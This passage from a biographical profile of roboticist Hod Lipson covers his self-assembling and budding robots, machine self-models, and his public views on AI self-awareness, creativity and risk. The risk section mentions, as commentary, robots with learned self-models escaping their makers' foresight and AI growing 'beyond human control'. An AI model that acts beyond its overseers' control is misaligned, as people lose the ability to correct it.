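| Tetrahedron with stick | 0.387 | 0.198 | 51% |

With the stick, the real tetrahedron covered less ground per cycle but moved faster, because a cycle took 16 seconds instead of 36. The table also shows that the reality gap was still there a quarter-century after the crawling robots at Brandeis, and friction was again the likely cause. The triangle, which did worst, tended to slide backward on the carpet.

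The robots could partly repair themselves. When its battery runs low, a link contracts and lets go of its neighbors. In one test, a tetrahedron attached to a fresh link, dropped its dead walking stick, rolled over twice and picked up the replacement. In another, a tetrahedron on a raised platform reached down through a slot and lifted a flat group of links so they could form a second tetrahedron. This worked in three of the ten attempts made after the last change to the setup. Robots that broke apart in a fall sometimes recovered their shape, but in several attempts the links rolled or flew out of reach.

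A person at a keyboard controlled the links in every physical experiment. The two conditions allow this because they restrict physical help and materials, but not who makes the decisions. The experiments therefore tested whether such bodies can grow, but hardly tested whether a robot could manage its own growth. Folding the tetrahedron was hard even for the operator. Wyder and colleagues adjusted the surroundings over 37 attempts, and the first success came on the sixth attempt after the last adjustment.

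They also ran 2,000 simulations with random commands. The diamond with a tail appeared in 44.3 percent of these, but the tetrahedron never did. Wyder and colleagues still concluded that links acting at random could "grow" on their own, given more time, since the operator had succeeded in so few attempts. That doesn't follow, because a practiced operator's success shows that the links can reach the shape but gives little idea of how often they would do so by chance.

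Columbia Engineering announced the work when it appeared in *Science Advances* in 2025. Wyder and colleagues called its applications "distant but inevitable". Each link cost more than $200 in materials, and the links had no sensors to find one another.

### Copying by budding

In October 2026 the lab returned to self-reproduction with *Robotic Budding* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a paper Lipson co-wrote. The team built robots from one type of module, a pair of triangular frames with two motorized joints and magnets at both ends. Three modules make a "trilobite" and five make a "seal". The parent robot moves to one spare module after another and attaches each to its body. The spares then fold from a flat arrangement into a second robot, and the two robots pull apart. This is called budding because the parent keeps all its own modules and the offspring consists entirely of the spares.

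A human operator steered the parent with three commands (step forward, turn left and turn right) and judged by eye whether each module had attached. The separation followed a programmed sequence. Zhang and colleagues reported one successful copy of each shape. The copies could move, but nobody had yet tested whether a copy could make another.

The budding robots collected modules scattered over the floor, whereas the cubes of 2005 took them from fixed feeding stations. But unlike the cubes, the budding robots needed a person to steer them to every part. Zhang and colleagues planned to replace the operator with sensors and automatic control. Gregory Chirikjian's objection about complex ready-made parts applies here too, because each module contains its own battery, motors and microcontroller.

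### Finding the variables, and a national institute

Lipson also continued to work on automating science at Columbia. Eureqa had depended on people to choose which quantities to measure. In 2022 Boyuan Chen, Lipson and several others described in *Nature Computational Science* a program that started from video and estimated the smallest number of variables needed to predict the coming frames. It used a neural network that learned to make these predictions while passing all the information it used through a narrow layer.

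The program estimated that the double pendulum had 4.7 variables, close to the four physicists use (an angle and a speed for each arm). Two of the variables it found roughly followed the angles of the arms, but the researchers could not match the others to anything familiar. The program also produced estimates for a lava lamp and a fire, but there were no accepted answers to check these against.

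The AI Institute in Dynamic Systems does this kind of work on a larger scale. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) set it up in July 2021 with $20 million. The University of Washington leads it, and Columbia and Harvard were its main partners at the start. The institute combines machine learning with physics-based models. Columbia Engineering's *Columbia University to Join $20 Million NSF Research Institute* (2021) names Lipson and the electrical engineer John Wright as joint leaders of Columbia's part. Lipson said in it that "businesses use AI primarily for prediction; scientists use AI for gaining insight".

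Columbia Magazine's *Columbia Engineering Cohosts $20 Million AI Research Institute* reports that Lipson and Wright's team was working partly on AI systems that can evaluate and improve their own functions. The institute's grant also helped pay for the whole-body self-model and the single-camera version.

The NSF has since renewed the institute with another $20 million for 2026 to 2031, according to UH News' *$20M grant renews UH role in AI research to improve engineering design* (2026). Columbia announced the grant on October 12, 2026. The opening of its announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, emphasizes training people to apply AI to manufacturing. Columbia Engineering's *Mechanical Engineering* news page shows the announcement with a photograph of Lipson talking to students around a table of robotics equipment.

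## What has he told the public about intelligent machines, and how has he been honored?

Outside robotics, Lipson is best known for arguing that machines can be self-aware. He means they can imagine themselves in the future, which he thinks some robots already do crudely. He has also argued that machines can be creative, and he talks about the future of AI with more excitement than alarm.

### Imagining oneself in the future

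For years Lipson was careful about how he described this work. In The San Juan Daily Star's *‘Consciousness’ in robots was once taboo. Now it’s the last word*, he recalled the advice about consciousness he had to follow as an assistant professor in the early 2000s: "Don't talk about the c-word; you won't get tenure." On New York public radio, in WNYC's *It's Time to Start Talking About Robot Morals* (2014), he warned that a roboticist could lose a job for saying the word.

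Lipson (2007) showed this caution in his best-known talk, *Building "self-aware" robots*. He told the TED conference about "self-models" but never used the title's phrase "self-aware" on stage. He showed an X-ray of a beetle beside a Swiss watch and said that engineers could make excellent parts but could not assemble them into anything as adaptive as the beetle. He proposed that they stop designing robots by hand and "let them evolve and learn, like children".

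In his TED talk, Lipson showed the four-legged robot that had learned its own body plan and a simulation of 1,000 cubes that had no goal. The cubes flipped at random, and before long groups that copied themselves began to take over. Nobody had to reward them, since anything that copies itself becomes more common. The talk has more than 1.5 million views on TED's site.

In Quanta Magazine's *Curious About Consciousness?* (2019), Lipson openly defined self-awareness, saying that "a system that can simulate itself is to some degree self-aware." The degree depends on how accurate the simulation is and how far into the future it extends. A robot that predicts where its hand will be in a second would rank near the bottom, far below a person who pictures life after retirement.

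Lipson went further and said that "Where is my hand going to move?" is the same question as "Why am I here?", only on a shorter time horizon. That is hard to accept, because a prediction can answer the first question, but even a longer forecast would not supply the reason needed to answer the second.

Lipson argues that evolution favors self-awareness because it is useful. An animal that can picture itself jumping a gap can reject a bad jump without trying it. In Columbia Engineering's *Unshackling Robots*, he conjectured that this advantage may have been the origin of human self-awareness. Experiments with robots can show that self-models are useful, but not that human self-awareness arose this way.

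He expects self-awareness in robots for much the same reason, since a robot with a self-model can detect damage and adapt to it. Lipson told Quanta Magazine that when the hand of the lab's 2019 robot arm was 16 centimeters off target, the robot could detect at once that something had broken. It needed only about 10 percent of the original period of random movement to correct its model. A robot can also use its self-model to practice a new task internally, so it sits still for a while and then does the task on the first attempt.

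A result from his lab may complicate this expectation. The Financial Times' *Can we make robots that eat other robots?* describes a lab meeting in early 2026 at which Adidev Jhunjhunwala presented the work on an emergent "self" in robot controllers. He found no "self" in smaller networks, which could not learn the tasks, or in larger ones, which memorized them. "If you have infinite capacity, you don't need to be self-aware," Lipson said. If so, self-awareness would not simply rise with a machine's abilities. But the "self" in that study was a stable group of artificial neurons, and nobody had shown that it simulated the robot's future.

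### Does a model of the body amount to awareness?

In the interview with Quanta, Lipson was defining self-awareness, but the San Juan Daily Star gives the ability to imagine yourself in the future as his criterion for consciousness. That is a much bigger claim, because most people take consciousness to include experience. In a 1974 essay, the philosopher Thomas Nagel called an organism conscious if "there is something that it is like to be that organism", and pointed out that a robot might have all the same functional states as a person and still experience nothing.

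Nagel wrote decades before Lipson built his robots, but the objection applies to them. A car's navigation system predicts where the car will be in an hour, and few people think it feels anything. A network that predicts the position of a gripper could also feel nothing.

Two other roboticists think Lipson's criterion leaves something out. Antonio Chella of the University of Palermo believes that consciousness can't exist without language, and builds robots that reason through an internal monologue. Josh Bongard, who built the four-legged robot with Lipson, believes that consciousness is essentially bodily as well as mental. Bongard's view is closer to that of Lipson, who told Quanta that he studies robots because a robot has actions, sensations and a boundary where the "self" ends.

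Lipson has replied to philosophers in general, though not to Nagel by name. He conceded to Quanta Magazine that "you can argue that our definition is not really self-awareness", but said the definition could be measured. His lab tests whether a robot can learn a self-model that is as good as or better than one an engineer writes by hand. Measurability is a sound reason to use the definition in research, but it doesn't answer Nagel, because a prediction error in centimeters doesn't show whether the robot feels anything.

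An ordinary factory arm with a good handwritten model can also simulate itself, so it is already somewhat self-aware by Lipson's definition. He could accept this, since he says self-awareness starts from "very trivial things". But then calling his robots self-aware would not describe what is new about them, which is that they learn the model themselves.

He has been frank about how far the research has to go. His lab was working on robots that model their own thinking as well as their bodies, and he told Quanta it was "completely a leap of faith" to believe that these models would lead to human-level cognition. In *Why Great Labs Need Breadth*, a Lab to Market Leadership podcast from about May 2026, he said the feeling of having cracked self-awareness "happens to me every other day."

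Lipson was stricter about chatbots. When a Google engineer claimed in 2022 that the company's chatbot LaMDA was conscious, Lipson objected that it was running "a code that is written to complete a task" and called it "a bit like cheating". But the robot arms in his lab also run code written to complete a task. A better objection, based on his own theory, is that LaMDA had no body and so had no clear boundary between itself and the world.

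### What counts as creative?

Lipson named his lab after creativity, another ability that people used to deny to machines. He told Columbia News that people believed computers could forecast the weather but could never design things or write music. One of the lab's projects was a retired factory robot that paints pictures.

In People Matters' *Dreaming in code*, Lipson used a photograph to explain what he means by creativity. A program learns to fill in one missing pixel, then two, then four, then whole patches, and finally the entire picture. "When it fills the blank page, that's creativity," he said.

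This is a fair sketch of how image generators learn, and it removes some of the mystery, but it is weaker as a definition of creativity. A program that had memorized a famous painting could fill the blank page with it, and nobody would call that creative, so the definition also needs a test of whether the result is new and worth having. Lipson returned to the subject in November 2026 in the first episode of Columbia Engineering's podcast *Moonshot*, where he discussed how he defines creativity and how engineers might design things with AI (Columbia Engineering, 2026).

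### Risk, ethics and who steers

In June 2009 Lipson gave a long interview to Galactica Sitrep, a fan blog about *Battlestar Galactica*, the television series in which robots rebel against humans. In the interview, *Evolutionary Robotics and Battlestar Galactica*, he said he did not expect an uprising. He reasoned that humans are both more intelligent and more compassionate than other animals, so machines should also develop empathy as they become more intelligent. He also expected machines to disagree among themselves, as people do.

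The argument is weak because humans having both intelligence and empathy doesn't show that one produced the other. Human empathy more likely came from evolving in groups whose members depended on each other than from intelligence alone, and a robot need not share that history. Lipson's claim that animals "cannot identify with other animals" is also doubtful, since biologists have reported signs of empathy in apes and even rats.

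In October 2009, Lipson appeared on a Canadian television panel with the novelist Cory Doctorow, the journalist Michael Belfiore and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warning that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Yudkowsky has long argued that a machine can be extremely intelligent without caring about people. The questions listed in Perimeter Institute's *The Agenda with Steve Paikin* (2009) included why anyone would want a more heavily robotized society and whether people have a choice.

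He returned to such questions in May 2014 at a live event in New York. According to The Greene Space's *How far have we come in developing artificial intelligence?*, the speakers discussed whether the Singularity, a predicted point at which machine intelligence grows beyond human control, was near and whether it should "worry or delight us". He also gave an interview for *Do You Trust This Computer?*, a 2018 documentary about the promise and dangers of AI.

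Lipson has repeatedly acknowledged that his own methods could reduce people's control over robots. In 2009 he said that people worry about losing "a little bit of control" over robots that evolve. After the 2019 experiments with the robot arm, he and Robert Kwiatkowski warned in Columbia Engineering's article that self-awareness "also implies some loss of control". A robot that can rewrite its self-model and plan from it will sometimes do things its makers did not foresee, but the same ability makes it useful when something breaks.

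Lipson usually advises people to steer AI. Evarts and Nisselson (2023) interviewed him about ChatGPT for Columbia in a piece titled "Don't Fear: Steer!" He told People Matters that AI is like a car with a powerful engine that "doesn't know where to go", so people have to drive. But in the same conversation he said that anyone who wants to be surprised by an AI must "stop telling it exactly what to do". These two pieces of advice are in tension, and he did not explain how much freedom is safe to give an AI.

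Since then he has expressed both worry and enthusiasm. In November 2024 he said in *Posthuman*, a Bloomberg documentary series, that "AI will kill us with love". Columbia Engineering's *Roboticist Hod Lipson Featured in New Bloomberg Docuseries* (2024) quotes the line without explaining it. In early 2026 he told the Financial Times that he was worried about the robots themselves, because nobody was preparing to look after them. "Imagine creating a billion people but not creating the hospitals," he said. He also expected a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, to replace jobs.

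In 2009, Lipson asked for open discussion between scientists and the public about whether to build intelligent machines and whether they would get out of control. In the remarks quoted here, he takes no position on government regulation or on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He also doesn't say whether companies should release their AI models for anyone to use and change, as he released the plans for Fab@Home.

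He has been more definite about timing. On the 2026 podcast he said that the methods behind today's AI also work for robots and that "we just need to pump in more compute". He expected this approach to solve physical intelligence in the early 2030s, after which "all bets are off". He thought the change would still take time to spread from one kind of work to another. Earlier on the podcast, he said that robots' bodies were "decades behind" AI.

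Mark Yim, who runs a modular robotics lab at the University of Pennsylvania, disagrees with Lipson about what is holding robots back. He told the Financial Times, "Now the hardware is the bottleneck." In 2000 Yim promised that modular robots would be versatile, affordable and reliable. By 2026 he said "they can't do anything, they're super expensive and they break all the time". Daniela Rus of MIT saw merit in self-reproducing robots as a futuristic idea but found the demonstrations "very simple as compared to the promise". The reality gap in the Truss Link experiments at Lipson's own lab supports Yim's view. More computing power may well produce better controllers, but it won't by itself make motors cheaper or joints stronger.

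### Two books with Melba Kurman

Lipson wrote two popular books with the technology writer Melba Kurman. The economic argument behind the evolved robots was that printing makes one-off objects affordable, and *Fabricated: The New World of 3D Printing* (2013) applies it to manufacturing in general. Lipson and Kurman also point out that an intricate object costs little more to print than a plain one. They therefore expected printing to spread well beyond factories, to places such as kitchens and hospitals.

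Lipson's forecast about food printing in the kitchen has not come true. "Food printing hasn't happened yet," he said on Lab to Market Leadership in 2026, after 20 years of working on it. "People are not buying into it." He still expects it to happen. He said 3D printing in general was growing by 25 percent a year, and printing with living cells now had its own journals and conferences. Printing replacement organs, the most ambitious goal of that work, was still in the future.

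In *Driverless: Intelligent Cars and the Road Ahead* (2016), Lipson and Kurman argue that deep neural networks gave cars the reliable vision that earlier self-driving cars lacked. They wanted cars to become fully autonomous rather than rely on a person to take over in an emergency, and they expected such cars on the streets within about a decade.

That forecast was largely right about the arrival of driverless cars, but not about how quickly they would change everyday driving. By 2026 Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, was carrying paying passengers without a driver in several American cities, but most new cars still needed a human driver. Lipson later became more cautious. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Be Creative?*, a podcast from Stern Strategy Group, the agency that books his talks, he said it would be some time before truly driverless cars were common on highways,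 because "they have to earn their place".

One unsourced figure puts combined sales of the two books at more than 250,000 copies, in seven languages. Biographies of Lipson often call *Fabricated* "award-winning" without naming the award.

### Honors and citation counts

Most of the honors listed on Lipson's Columbia Engineering profile come from magazines. The main professional honor is a lecture for the US National Academy of Engineering. A biography on the podcast Artificial Intelligence and You adds faculty awards from the National Science Foundation and DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, but gives no years. The National Science Foundation award is probably a CAREER award, the foundation's best-known grant for early-career faculty.

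| Year | Giver | Honor |
|---|---|---|
| **Professional** | | |
| 2012 | National Academy of Engineering | Annual Gilbreth Lecturer |
| Not given | National Science Foundation | Faculty award |
| Not given | DARPA | Faculty award |
| **Press** | | |
| 2011 | Forbes | One of the top seven data scientists in the world |
| 2011 | Popular Science | Lab among the 25 "most awesome" in the US |
| 2009 | Discover | Work among the year's 25 most important discoveries |
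| 2007 | Esquire | "Best & Brightest" |
| 2007 | Popular Mechanics | Breakthrough Award |
| 2000 | TIME | Work among the year's most important events |

The press lists show public attention to the work, but they are weaker evidence of its scientific quality than an award judged by other engineers. The dates of the TIME and Discover entries match those of the evolved robots (2000) and the equation-finding program (2009). Apart from his named professorship, the profile lists no honor after 2012.

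His citation count has grown a great deal since then. Pransky put it at more than 20,000 in 2019, and the host of Lab to Market Leadership put it at more than 50,000 in 2026. Google Scholar, which counts citations automatically and tends to give high totals, showed more than 60,000 on July 1, 2026. It also showed an h-index of 95, meaning that 95 of his publications had at least 95 citations each. These totals credit every co-author in full, so they include citations to papers that other people led, such as Jason Yosinski's 2014 study of neural networks.
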